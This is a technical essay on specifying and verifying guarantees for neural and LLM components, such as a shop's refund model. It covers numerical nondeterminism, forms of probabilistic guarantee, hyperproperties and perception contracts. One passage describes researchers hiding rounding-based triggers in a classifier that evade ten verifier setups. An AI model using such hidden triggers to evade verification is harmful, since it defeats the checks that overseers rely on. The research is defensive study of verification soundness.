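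Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a proof about a neural network. They trained two small image classifiers to withstand slight changes to an image, then darkened an image until a verifier, MIPVerify, could only just prove that the classifier would withstand such changes. Next they found a nearby image that was almost misclassified, and made random changes of less than a millionth to its pixels to find a version that rounding errors would cause the network to misclassify. They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the running network mislabelled, although the verifier had ruled out any such image.

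*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations around unaltered test images, so the problem is not limited to artificially darkened ones. Jia and Rinard argue that without a bound on the rounding error, nobody knows whether a safety margin is large enough, for example when the guarantee is proved for a distance of 0.1 but claimed only for 0.09999.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, while a practically sound one bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. A simplified version of one of their examples shows how a verifier can be theoretically sound but not practically sound. A verifier that computes 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ from left to right in double precision gets 2, the exact answer. A server that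 computes 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0, because each time it adds 1 to 2⁵³, the result rounds back to 2⁵³.

They hid sums of this kind inside a classifier of handwritten digits and used the result to trigger wrong labels. One network labeled 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. Another, running on a GPU, scored 98.11 percent with batches of ten images and 0.11 percent with one image at a time. None of the ten verifier setups they tested caught all the hidden triggers.

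An attacker has to build such networks deliberately, so these results give little evidence of how often a network built without that intent violates the property proved for it. They do show that a proof about the exact network can fail for the deployed one. Szász and colleagues treat the output of a deployed network as the set of all results with positive probability, and require every result in the set to be safe. This is the same test as M ∩ A ⊆ G, where M is the deployed component.

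They conclude that practical soundness needs strong assumptions about the deployment. If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rule are all fixed and known, a verifier can follow the same steps and its bounds will hold. Jia and Rinard likewise ask verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Alternatively, they suggest restricting the network to coarse, evenly spaced values, so that rounding to the nearest one removes the error completely. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) continues this work. Both groups tested networks with only a few layers, though, and proving R1 for a large language model would be far harder even in exact arithmetic.

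### Whether to remove the variation

Thinking Machines Lab wants engineers to find and fix the causes of numerical differences as they would any other bug. It rejects as "defeatism" the attitude that a little more randomness does not matter in a system that is already random. These differences also matter in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored outputs. The training program recomputes the token probabilities, and small mismatches with the server's values can ruin training. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with default settings, while a run with matching numbers stayed stable.

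Joshi and colleagues take the opposite side. They distinguish three goals: outputs that are identical to the last bit, a stable distribution of outputs, and a stable meaning or outcome. They argue that most applications need the second or third. They also object to judging a component by one greedy reply, but this objection has less force against batch invariance, because a batch-invariant server can sample tokens at temperature 1 with a different seed for each call and still reproduce any call later.

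For the shop, the main benefit is that counterexamples become reproducible. If a customer receives a 100-euro refund on a 90-euro order, a developer can rerun the message, see the same refund, change the instructions and check whether the change worked. With greedy decoding, the component is also a function of its input as long as the configuration stays fixed, so one run shows what it does with that message, whereas even 50 good runs on an ordinary server would leave some doubt.

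The shop would still not know how the component handles untested messages. Determinism also doesn't guarantee correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that scores every token zero would be perfectly deterministic.

Whether this is worth the slowdown depends on the contract. If the shop promises only that violations are rare, it can treat numerical variation as another source of randomness and use a deterministic mode mainly for debugging. *LLM-42* says this is how most people used such modes at the start of 2026. If the shop wants to claim that R1 always holds on a fixed list of messages, it also needs determinism in service, because a message that passed the test could otherwise fail at a busy hour.

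### What to write in the assumption

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of the prompt, the seed, the model, the deployment, the fixed kernel choices and the state of the batch. Batch invariance removes only the last of these, so the contract has to name the others. If the shop runs the model on its own servers, it could add the following to the assumption about the order record:

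- The model is the version whose weights match the checksum in the contract.
- It runs on four H100 GPUs, with the model divided across all four.
- Weights and calculations are in BF16.
- SGLang 0.5.19 serves it in deterministic mode, with the FlashAttention 3 kernel.
- Decoding is greedy.

The list should include the number of GPUs because splitting a model across a different number of them changes the order of its sums. The guarantees from Xin and colleagues and from Qin and colleagues don't carry over to a different kind of hardware or precision. If any item on the list changes, the shop should treat the component as new and repeat its tests.

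It should also check the fourth line on its own model, given what happened with Gemma3-4B. One way is to run the same few hundred messages alone, in mixed batches, and after similar requests have left stored calculations behind, then compare the scores bit for bit. For a seeded component, the mixed batches should include requests with other sampling settings, because Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed whenever one request in the batch used greedy or top-p decoding.

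A shop that rents its model usually cannot fix the hardware, the precision or the serving mode. It can name the model version and save any configuration details the provider reveals. OpenAI, for example, has offered a "system fingerprint" with its replies, which Joshi and colleagues describe as a way to track changes. The shop has to count the remaining numerical variation towards the violation probability. It should also test at both busy and quiet hours, because tests run only at night may miss the batch sizes that occur during a sale.

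## Deciding whether the guarantee concerns each input or a distribution

A refund component with a violation probability of 0.001 might overpay on any order about once in a thousand tries, or it might settle nearly every order correctly but overpay every time a customer with a voucher quotes the list price. Before the shop puts a number in its contract, it has to decide whether the number limits the risk on each order or only the average over all orders.

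### Three forms of guarantee

Let x stand for an input that satisfies the assumption (a message and an order record) and y for the component's output. A run is then a pair (x, y), and G contains the acceptable pairs. The shop can choose between three forms of guarantee:

- **Pointwise guarantee:** for every x and every y that the component can produce, (x, y) ∈ G. Read aloud: "Whatever order arrives, and however the random draws fall, the refund is acceptable."
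- **Per-input bound:** for every x, P[(x, y) ∉ G] ≤ ε, where only y is random. Read aloud: "Whatever order arrives, the chance of an unacceptable refund on that order is at most ε."
- **Average bound:** P[(x, y) ∉ G] ≤ ε, where x comes at random from the input distribution D and y is random too. Read aloud: "If an order arrives in the way orders usually do, the chance of an unacceptable refund is at most ε."

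A pointwise guarantee implies the per-input bound for any ε, even zero. The per-input bound implies the average bound with the same ε, because the average of numbers that are all at most ε is also at most ε. This holds for every distribution D over allowed inputs, so a shop with a per-input bound doesn't need to know which orders are common.

Neither implication works in reverse. Suppose the average bound is 0.001 and voucher orders make up 2 percent of all orders. If every violation falls on a voucher order, those orders can fail at a rate of 0.001/0.02, or 5 percent. In general, an average bound of ε allows a group that makes up a share w of the inputs to fail at a rate of up to ε/w. An average bound of 0.001 thus doesn't limit the failure rate for a group that makes up one order in a thousand or less.

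If the component is deterministic, each input has a violation chance of either 0 or 1, so a per-input bound with any ε below 1 is the same as a pointwise guarantee. A shop that uses greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server therefore has only two distinct forms to choose from, pointwise and average. If it samples without truncation, all three forms are distinct, but the pointwise one is false for R1 because every text has a nonzero chance of being output.

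### Two components with the same failure rate

Of the two components from the opening, X has a 0.001 chance of failing on each input, while Y always fails on one input in a thousand and never fails on the rest.

| Chance of failure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at an order from D | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Three attempts at an order from D, all failing | 0.000000001 | 0.001 |
| One attempt at an order that someone has picked to cause a failure | 0.001 | 1 |

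The second row assumes that a checker recognises each failure and asks the component to try again, and that X's attempts are independent. The chance that all three fail is then 0.001³, or one in a billion. Y gains nothing, because an order that defeats it once defeats it every time. (The shop's existing retries follow only replies without a number, so they do not catch excessive refunds.)

The third row matters because customers write their own messages. A customer who uses the wrong wording by chance, or an attacker who searches for it, can collect an excessive refund from Y on every try. With X, the same person would need about a thousand tries on average to get one.

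An ordinary test of 1,000 different orders, run once each, does not distinguish X from Y, because the shop should expect about one failure from either. The shop can tell them apart by repeating a failed order ten times. X will pass all ten repeats with 99 percent probability, and Y will fail all ten. Rerunning failures takes little effort and shows whether retries would help.

Most real components probably lie between X and Y. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding agent repeatedly, it solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, which is closer to Y. A refund component may well behave similarly, because particular wordings raise the scores of particular amounts.

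In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured how an average can hide differences between conditions. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. It estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images and 53.87 percent of dark ones. From such error rates they calculated the chance that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 time steps, assuming it very probably starts on the line. The chance was at most 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. When they pooled the images regardless of lighting, the result was 0.307, which is about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one.

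Their remedy, a separate model for each lighting condition, suggests a compromise for contracts. The shop can divide its orders into groups, such as voucher orders, orders without a voucher and messages in a foreign language, and set a bound on the average for each group. More groups bring the contract closer to a per-input bound, but each group needs its own tests. If every group contained a single order, the shop could not test them all because most messages arrive only once.

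### Guarantees that no single run can break

Suppose a test ends with a 100-euro refund on the 90-euro order. This run disproves the pointwise version of R1 but not a bound of 0.001, because a component that meets the bound can still occasionally produce such runs.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of this difference. A trace property is a set P of acceptable runs. A component M, treated as the set of its possible runs, satisfies the property if M ⊆ P, so we can check each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable components, and M satisfies it if M ∈ H. Checking this may require looking at many runs together. Every trace property P can also be expressed as a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

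One of their examples is response time. A single slow run can break the rule "the mean response time in each run is below one second", but it cannot break the rule "the mean response time over all runs is below one second", because faster runs may make up for it.

*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) lists mean response time, reliability and security requirements as qualities that engineers can judge only from several runs. Its main example is non-interference, which requires that secret data have no effect on what an ordinary user sees. Suppose the shop keeps a private score of each customer's value and does not want it to affect refunds. In one run, a customer with a low score gets 45 euros for a broken vase. In another, a customer with a high score sends the same message about an identical order and gets 90. Each refund looks acceptable by itself, and only comparing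 the two gives evidence that the score affects refunds.

If the component samples, even two runs are not proof, since the amounts could differ by chance. The shop would have to compare how often each amount occurs with low and high scores. The violation probability also depends on how often runs occur, which a plain set of runs does not record. Clarkson and Schneider handle this by including probabilities in the record of a run. If each run lists the probability of every token drawn, a trained model and one with random weights are represented by different sets of runs, and a hyperproperty can limit the total probability of the bad runs.

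Some hyperproperties are fairly easy to check on small systems. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for systems with finitely many states. Rules of the form "for all pairs of runs" are among the easiest to check, and each alternation between "for all" and "there exists" makes checking exponentially harder. These methods need a complete model of the system's states, and nobody has a usable one for a large language model.

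### Why removing behaviours can break an average

In the classical theory, a component that keeps only some of an approved component's behaviours is always safe to install, because if M ⊆ G and M′ ⊆ M, then M′ ⊆ G. Programmers rely on this when they start with a loose design and narrow it down.

The rule that removing behaviours preserves a guarantee fails for averages. Suppose a component has three equally likely runs, which take 1, 1 and 4 seconds. The mean is 2 seconds, so the component satisfies a limit of 3 seconds on the mean. If the two fast runs are removed, the component always takes 4 seconds and breaks the limit.

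The same can happen to the refund component when the shop switches from sampling to greedy decoding. Suppose one order in a thousand is a voucher order whose message quotes the list price. On these orders the model gives 100 euros, an overpayment, a probability of 60 percent and 90 euros a probability of 40 percent. On all other orders it almost never overpays. With sampling, the average violation probability is 0.001 × 0.6, or 0.0006. Greedy decoding only removes behaviours, but it always picks 100 euros on the voucher orders, so the average rises to 0.001. A contract with ε = 0.0008 holds before the change and fails after it. If the model had given 100 euros a probability of 40 percent instead, greedy decoding would have removed these violations.

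Clarkson and Schneider show that secrets can cause the same problem, using a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on it. If a programmer keeps only the option that outputs the secret bit, the program always reveals it.

Incer and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a hypercontract as a set of acceptable environments and a set of acceptable implementations, where the members of both sets are whole components. One hypercontract refines another if its environments include all of the other's and its implementations are all among the other's. Under this definition, approval of the sampled refund component does not extend to the greedy one.

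A conic hypercontract is a compact notation for requirements that still hold when behaviours are removed from a component. It lists the largest acceptable components, and every subset of a listed component is also acceptable. A classical guarantee needs only one entry, the set G ∪ ¬A. An average bound does not fit this notation, because a subset of an acceptable component may be unacceptable.

### When nobody can write the guarantee as a formula

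A guarantee can also be hard to state for a component that involves no randomness, such as an image classifier in a car's automatic brake that always gives the same answer for the same pixels. A pointwise guarantee might be that if the image contains a pedestrian, the output is "pedestrian". To check this, an engineer needs a rule that separates images with a pedestrian from all others. A formula over pixel values that did this could replace the network, but none is known.

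Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks how one would specify "a car". Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider it very hard, if not impossible, to formally specify a task that imitates human perception. R2 has the same difficulty because the refund the policy grants depends on what the customer's message means.

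Seshia and colleagues do find many narrower properties that engineers can write down. They classify these by meaning and also by whether a single run can reveal a violation. Applied to a deterministic version of the refund component, some of their categories look like this:

| Kind of specification | Example | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output relation | The refund never exceeds the order total (R1) | One run |
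| Robustness around one fixed input | Misspelling a word in this message leaves the refund at 90 euros | One run |
| Robustness for all inputs | Two messages that differ by one misspelling get the same refund | Two runs |
| Monotonicity | Of two customers with otherwise identical cases, the one who paid more does not get less | Two runs |
| Fairness between groups | Customers in different regions are equally likely to get a full refund | Frequencies over many runs |

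According to Seshia and colleagues, the properties that compare two runs are in theory not much harder to test or verify than ordinary ones. But all of these properties together would not amount to R2. A component that refunds zero on every order satisfies the properties in every row except the second.

For perception, they suggest starting with the whole system, whose purpose is easier to state. For example, an automatic brake should keep the car at least a certain distance from any obstacle while the car is moving. This requirement is stated in terms of distances and speeds, not pixels. R1 similarly comes from what the payment component needs.

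### Contracts on learned vision

A perception contract turns such a system requirement into a requirement on the network. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) developed the approach for a lane-keeping car. They point out that "stay inside the lane" is a clear requirement, even though a lane is hard to define by pixel brightness.

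The contract assigns to each true position x a set C(x) of estimates that the network may return. If the car is 20 centimetres left of centre, for instance, C(x) might contain every estimate from 10 to 35 centimetres left. The contract has to meet two conditions:

1. **Conformance:** for every position and every permitted lighting or weather condition, the network's estimate lies in C(x).
2. **Correctness:** if the controller receives any estimate from C(x), the vehicle stays safe.

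Engineers can prove correctness mathematically because they have equations for the vehicle and the controller. They can only test conformance, which is a pointwise guarantee on the network. Hsieh and colleagues chose the largest sets that kept the car safe, then measured how often the network's estimates fell inside them. The match exceeded 90 percent in some conditions and was poor in others.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) apply the method to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. They define conformance over every position and environment, but note that real networks are unlikely to achieve it. In practice they use the share of cases from a distribution D in which the estimate lies in C(x), so the guarantee is an average bound over D. The vision software is deterministic for a given image, so all the randomness comes from the choice of position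 and lighting.

They aimed for at least 90 percent conformance. When the calculated flight paths left the safe region, their algorithm removed lighting conditions, which strengthened the assumption, and built a new contract. After 12 rounds, the contract passed the safety calculation, with 92.4 percent conformance on about 40,000 samples. The removed conditions included some in which glare from a low sun hid the runway markings.

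All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions were safe, while eight of ten landings in the removed conditions were unsafe. In a second case study, a drone flew through a series of gates under a contract with only 72.4 percent conformance. It safely completed all 20 test flights in the permitted conditions and broke the requirement in 19 of 20 flights outside them.

These results support the choice of assumptions well, but they do not prove that the aircraft lands safely, because the proof requires full conformance and the network did not achieve it. The remaining evidence is the 30 landings, and a system that failed 5 percent of the time would still have about a 21 percent chance of passing all 30.

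The conformance figure also depends heavily on D. On the estimates the aircraft made during the 30 landings, conformance was 98.6 percent instead of 92.4 percent. For the drone, it rose from 72.4 percent to 93.6 percent. Only the mix of positions and conditions had changed, not the contracts or the networks, so a conformance figure should be reported with its distribution.

A rate per estimate also does not translate directly into a rate per landing. With 98.6 percent of estimates meeting the contract, about 14 of the roughly 1,000 estimates in each landing broke it, yet every landing was safe. The controller can recover from an occasional bad estimate, but a long series of them might be fatal. This is another reason for the shop's ε to cover a whole complaint rather than a single reply.

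In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), Miao, Darir and Mitra used a contract in reverse while a car was driving. Their program works out which true positions could have produced the network's estimate, then steers as if the car were in the riskiest of them. They tested it in 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 when it knew its true position. With the vision networks alone, it was safe in the nine with clear weather and unsafe in the 45 with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added only 2.8 percent to the driving time.

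Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car is always safe if the true position is always among the positions the program considers. On test data, this condition held 91.2 percent of the time, and they traced all 12 remaining failures to scenarios in which it did not hold. The theorem is sound, but it assumes the condition holds for every input, while the test data only show how often it holds on average.

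The uncorrected networks also behaved like component Y, with failures that depended entirely on the weather. A contract based on measurements in clear weather would not reveal these failures. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of perception contracts in general, that a new environment can violate their assumptions.

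### What a local robustness proof covers

Researchers have obtained real pointwise guarantees for neural networks by asking a narrower question. Take an image x₀ that a person has labelled "pedestrian". The network f is locally robust at x₀ if

f(x) = "pedestrian" for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖x − x₀‖ measures how much the pixels differ and δ is a small distance. Nobody has to define a pedestrian here, because a person has already labelled the central image and a tiny change to the pixels should not alter what it shows.

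A proof of this property covers far more images than anyone could test, and it needs no input distribution or ε. The proof rules out every attack on that image by an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly. Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can still invalidate the proof for the deployed network.

The proof does not apply to images far from x₀. Boetius and Leue (2023) observe in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that such proofs cover only small regions around known inputs, and that a network in use will very probably meet inputs outside all of them. For example, a car's next camera image will usually differ from every labelled image by much more than δ.

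Requiring the same property everywhere, so that any two images within δ of each other get the same label, would force the network to give every image the same label. One can blend a photograph of a pedestrian into a photograph of an empty road in steps smaller than δ. Each step must preserve the label, so both photographs must have the same one.

Boetius and Leue describe two ways to avoid this problem. A specification can allow the network's scores to change by a small amount between nearby images, or it can let the network return an extra label, "not robust here", near the boundary between classes. Both specifications are hyperproperties because they compare two runs. To check them with existing verifiers, Boetius and Leue join several networks into one. The first part generates every pair of nearby inputs, two copies of the original network process them, and the last part outputs a negative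 number if the results violate the specification. The verifier only has to prove that the combined network never outputs a negative number, which is a trace property.

Robustness also differs from correctness. If the network mislabels x₀, proving that it gives the same answer nearby only shows that the error is stable. Seshia asks whether the pixel changes could occur in practice and whether a mistake would affect the car. In his braking example, some misclassifications are harmless and others are hazardous. Larger changes, such as evening light, may alter nearly every pixel but not what the image shows.

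Even choosing a distance is harder for text. "I have not received my refund" and "I have now received my refund" differ by one letter but require different responses. A shop can instead list the changes that should not matter, such as 200 common misspellings, and apply all of them to each test message.

These forms can be usefully combined. Seshia and colleagues include a robustness measure that takes the worst case over small changes to an input and then averages over inputs from D. The shop could write, "For at least 99.9 percent of messages from D, none of the listed misspellings leads to a refund above the order total." With greedy decoding in a fixed, batch-invariant configuration, the shop can check all 200 variants of a message by running each once. The result for that message is then certain, and the shop has to estimate only the share of messages in D that pass.

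### Choosing a form for the refund contract

Testing can establish a per-input bound only if the shop can list every input. Suppose the shop sells gift cards in five values and lets customers choose one of twelve fixed complaints. If the component receives nothing else, it has 60 possible inputs, and the shop can run each one thousands of times. For free-text messages, an average bound is the practical choice, with separate limits for groups, such as voucher orders, where a failure is more likely or more expensive.

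The same form suits R2, except that people must decide which runs count as violations. The shop could ask two clerks to judge a sample of refunds and set a rule for settling disagreements. R2 would still lack a formula, but an average bound needs judgements only on the sampled cases, whereas a pointwise guarantee would need one for every message a customer could write.

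## Writing the guarantee with a violation probability

An average bound for R1 caps the chance that r > T at ε. Before the shop can measure that chance, it has to decide which parts of the system are random and how to count runs that violate the assumption. Researchers have made these choices differently since 2008, and the same component can score 0.99 under one definition and 0.90 under another.

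### Where the randomness comes from

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, keep the classical sets of behaviours and make some of the component's inputs random. The contract's author gives a probability distribution for those inputs, and the others may take any value. A component M satisfies the contract with level β if

P[{ω : M ∩ {ω} ⊆ G}] ≥ β,

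where ω is one history of the random inputs and M ∩ {ω} contains the runs of M with that history. Read aloud: "With probability at least β, the random inputs take values for which the component keeps its guarantee, whatever the other inputs do." The level β corresponds to 1 − ε. A buyer can hand such a contract to a supplier and ask for a component that keeps the guarantee with level 0.9 under the given distribution.

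All the randomness in this theory comes from the component's surroundings. A refund component that samples its output fits the theory if the shop treats the seed as another random input. The shop can also treat the server's load as an input that may take any value. Suppose one complaint in 1,000 leads to an overpayment only on a quiet server, and a different one in 1,000 only on a busy server. The component overpays on one complaint in 1,000 under either load, but its level is 0.998 because both kinds of complaint count as failures, since each fails under some load. This is a cautious way to handle an input when nobody knows how often it takes each value.

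Delahaye and Caillaud considered measuring availability, the share of time a component keeps its guarantee, but found that these figures do not combine. Two components that each keep their guarantees 90 percent of the time may fail at different times, in which case both guarantees hold together only 80 percent of the time. Their later paper with Axel Legay, *Probabilistic Contracts* (2011), covers both availability and reliability and reduces the checks to standard verification problems. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* (2012) instead puts the probabilities in the component, where they describe how much its behaviour may vary.

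Li and colleagues write the probability into the assumption and the guarantee. They use stochastic signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statement is a chance constraint,

P{μ(v) ≤ 0} ≥ p,

where v is a random quantity and μ is a function of it. For R1, the shop could write P{r − T ≤ 0} ≥ 0.999. Read aloud: "The refund stays within the order total with probability at least 0.999." A chance constraint is either true or false of a system, so a component still either satisfies the contract or fails it. The randomness comes from a noise term in the equations for the whole control loop, which can represent disturbances in the component, in its surroundings or in both.

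In this language, a contract's author can put "at every step from 1 to 100" in front of a chance constraint but not inside it. For 100 refunds, the constraint then limits the chance of an overpayment to 0.001 on each refund, but the chance of at least one overpayment can still be as high as 0.1. Li and colleagues check their contracts by translating them into optimisation problems, which requires equations for the system and its noise. Nobody has usable equations like these for a large language model, so the shop can use the notation but not the checking method.

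Hampus and Nyberg, in *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, describe a component by the probabilities of its outputs for each input. Their contract has a bound p, and a component satisfies it if

for every x in A, P[(x, y) ∈ G] ≥ p,

where only the output y is random. Read aloud: "On every input that the assumption allows, the component keeps its guarantee with probability at least p." This is the per-input bound, with p = 1 − ε. The randomness comes from the component, but if another component produces the input, that component's probabilities enter the calculation too.

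One of their examples is a backup generator that the main generator has to charge. The contract assumes that the main generator supplies at least 1 kilowatt for the first three hours. When its output first falls below that level, the backup must supply 1 kilowatt for the next two hours with probability at least 0.8. The bound applies to every output pattern the main generator could produce after a proper charge. In *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, Hampus and Nyberg develop a more general theory that includes both probabilistic and ordinary contracts as special cases. A refund system needs both, because its payment component is ordinary code.

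### Implication or conditional probability

A run outside the assumption cannot break a classical contract, but it can distort a probability. Suppose A holds in 10 percent of runs, and 1 percent of all runs satisfy A but break G. The shop could report either of two numbers:

P(A implies G) = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

P(G given A) = 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.90

The implication counts every run outside A as a success. The conditional probability leaves those runs out and measures how the component does when its assumption holds. The violation rates under the two definitions differ by a factor of P(A):

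1 − P(G given A) = (1 − P(A implies G)) / P(A)

The table shows a component that breaks its guarantee in 10 percent of the runs that satisfy the assumption.

| Runs that satisfy A | Runs that satisfy A but break G | P(A implies G) | P(G given A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.90 |

The component is equally unreliable in every row. A supplier who reports the probability of the implication can therefore raise it by adding conditions to the assumption. For example, if a contract assumes messages in Finnish and only one customer in 1,000 writes in Finnish, a component that overpays on every Finnish message still scores 0.999.

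The probability of the implication is still useful, because subtracting it from 1 gives the share of all runs in which the component is at fault. In the example above, a shop with 10,000 runs a month can expect 100 violations. But this share changes with P(A). If A held in 50 percent of runs, the probability of the implication would fall from 0.99 to 0.95 even if the component worked as before. The conditional probability would stay at 0.90, provided that the mix of cases within A stayed the same. The shop should put the conditional probability in its contract and report P(A) beside it, so that a reader can calculate the expected number of violations.

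Delahaye and Caillaud use the implication because they work with saturated contracts, in which G already contains every run outside A. Hampus and Nyberg avoid the problem by setting the bound on each input, so how rarely the assumption holds doesn't matter. Li and colleagues also use an implication, but between two statements about the whole system. For example, a contract could require that if at least 95 percent of order records are correct, at least 99.9 percent of refunds stay within the total. Under this contract, a few incorrect records do not release the component from its guarantee.

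Descriptions of probabilistic contracts can be ambiguous on this point. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts for AI agents in which a layer guarantees a property with a certain probability if its assumption holds. That wording suggests P(G given A), but the paper's formula uses P(G), the probability of the guarantee whether or not the assumption holds. In the example above, P(G) could be anything from 0.09 to 0.99, depending on what happens in the 90 percent of runs outside A. For conditional distributions, the paper refers readers to *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025).

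Bensalem and colleagues also suggest letting a small breach of the assumption weaken the guarantee in proportion instead of cancelling it. This would suit the shop if an order total were wrong by a cent. But it requires a measure of how far a run is from meeting the assumption, and no satisfactory measure exists for the meaning of a customer's message.

A guarantee can contain the same kind of implication. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* distinguishes an assumption, which the surroundings must satisfy, from a trigger, an event that creates an obligation during the run. A refund request is a trigger. If 30 percent of messages ask for a refund and the component correctly pays nothing on the others, R1 holds trivially for 70 percent of messages. A violation probability of 0.001 over all messages allows a violation rate of about 0.0033 on refund requests. The shop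 can avoid this by setting ε for messages that ask for a refund and writing a separate line for the rest.

### Refinement with a number

In the classical theory, a contract with a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee can always replace the original. A smaller ε makes a contract stronger if nothing else changes, but the effect of changing the assumption is less straightforward.

Suppose the shop's contract assumes messages in English and allows a conditional violation probability of 0.001. A supplier offers a component with the same guarantee and ε for messages in any language. Under the classical rule, the shop could accept it without further tests. But if 20 percent of messages are in English and all the violations fall on them, the component can break the guarantee on 0.5 percent of English messages, five times the shop's limit. The rule still holds for the implication, because every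 run that satisfies the shop's assumption and breaks G also satisfies the supplier's weaker assumption. It also holds for a per-input bound, which covers each English message separately. A shop that uses conditional averages has to ask the supplier for the violation rate on English messages or measure it itself.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and a component breaks G with probability 0.0011. Over 10,000 complaints, the shop should expect 11 violations instead of 10. Hampus and Nyberg treat a specification as a set of permitted behaviours, and this component falls outside that set, just as one that overpays on every order does. It also fails under Li and colleagues' definition, because their chance constraint would be false. The verdict is still yes or no, as in a classical contract, but it now applies to a probability, so one bad run no longer decides it.

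Delahaye and Caillaud grade how well a component satisfies a contract rather than only passing or failing it. The near miss satisfies the contract with level 0.9989, and the buyer can decide whether that is enough. They also grade refinement. One contract refines another with level γ if a run that satisfies the first guarantee also satisfies the second with probability γ. A component that satisfies the first contract with level β then satisfies the second with level at least β × γ.

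They apply this to a system whose buyer divides the work between two suppliers on the assumption that a certain fault never occurs, and later learns that it can. The buyer can keep the contracts for both parts and only has to work out γ. Similarly, suppose the refund component satisfies R1 with level 0.999 under a contract that assumes T is correct. The shop then finds that T is too high in 0.2 percent of records because its software sometimes leaves out a voucher. It wants a new contract that limits refunds to what the customer actually paid, even when the record is wrong. In the worst case, all of those records lead to overpayments, so γ is about 0.998 and the component satisfies the new contract with level 0.997.

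This kind of refinement requires both contracts to use the same distribution for the random inputs they share. A contract based on last year's complaints therefore does not refine one based on this year's, whatever levels they specify.

Hampus and Nyberg give an algorithm for checking that the contracts for the parts of a system refine the contract for the whole. It groups all possible runs by which assumptions and guarantees they satisfy, and treats each group's probability as a variable. It then looks for probabilities that satisfy the contracts for the parts but break the one for the whole. If there are none, the refinement holds. If it finds some, it returns "unknown", because it checks each part's bound only on average over the permitted inputs. The probabilities it found may break a part's bound on some individual input, in which case they do not disprove the refinement.

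### Hard and soft constraints in a session

An agent's session can contain dozens of steps, and some lapses are less serious than others. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, divides the constraints on an agent into hard ones, which it must satisfy at every step, and soft ones, from which it may depart for a time. A spending limit is a hard constraint, and a professional tone is a soft one. Let H(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step t, and S(t) the share of soft constraints. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session of N steps if two conditions hold:

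P[H(t) = 1 at every step t, given the preconditions] ≥ p

P[whenever S(t) < 1 − δ, S(t′) ≥ 1 − δ for some t′ between t and t + k, given the preconditions] ≥ p

The contract guarantees that if the session starts properly, then with probability at least p the agent never breaks a hard constraint, and with probability at least p it recovers, within k steps and before the session ends, from every serious lapse in the soft constraints.

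Suppose the refund agent has ten soft constraints, with δ = 0.1 and k = 3. It may break one of them throughout the session, because S(t) = 0.9 is within the tolerance. If it breaks three at step 4, it must return to breaking at most one by step 7. If it breaks three at the last step, it has no time to recover and fails the condition. The definition bounds the probability of each condition separately, so the probability that both hold could be as low as 2p − 1, or 0.98 when p is 0.99.

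Some later papers describe δ and k incorrectly. According to Bensalem and colleagues, a contract holds "with probability at least p, confidence 1−δ, over windows of k steps". In the definition, δ is a share of soft constraints, not a statistical confidence parameter, and k is the time allowed for recovery. If p = 0.99 applied to each window of three steps, a 30-step session would contain ten windows, and the agent could break a hard constraint in nearly 10 percent of sessions if the windows were independent, whereas the definition allows 1 percent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) warns of another misreading, in which the agent may never depart from the soft constraints by more than δ. This is stricter than the definition because it leaves no room for recovery.

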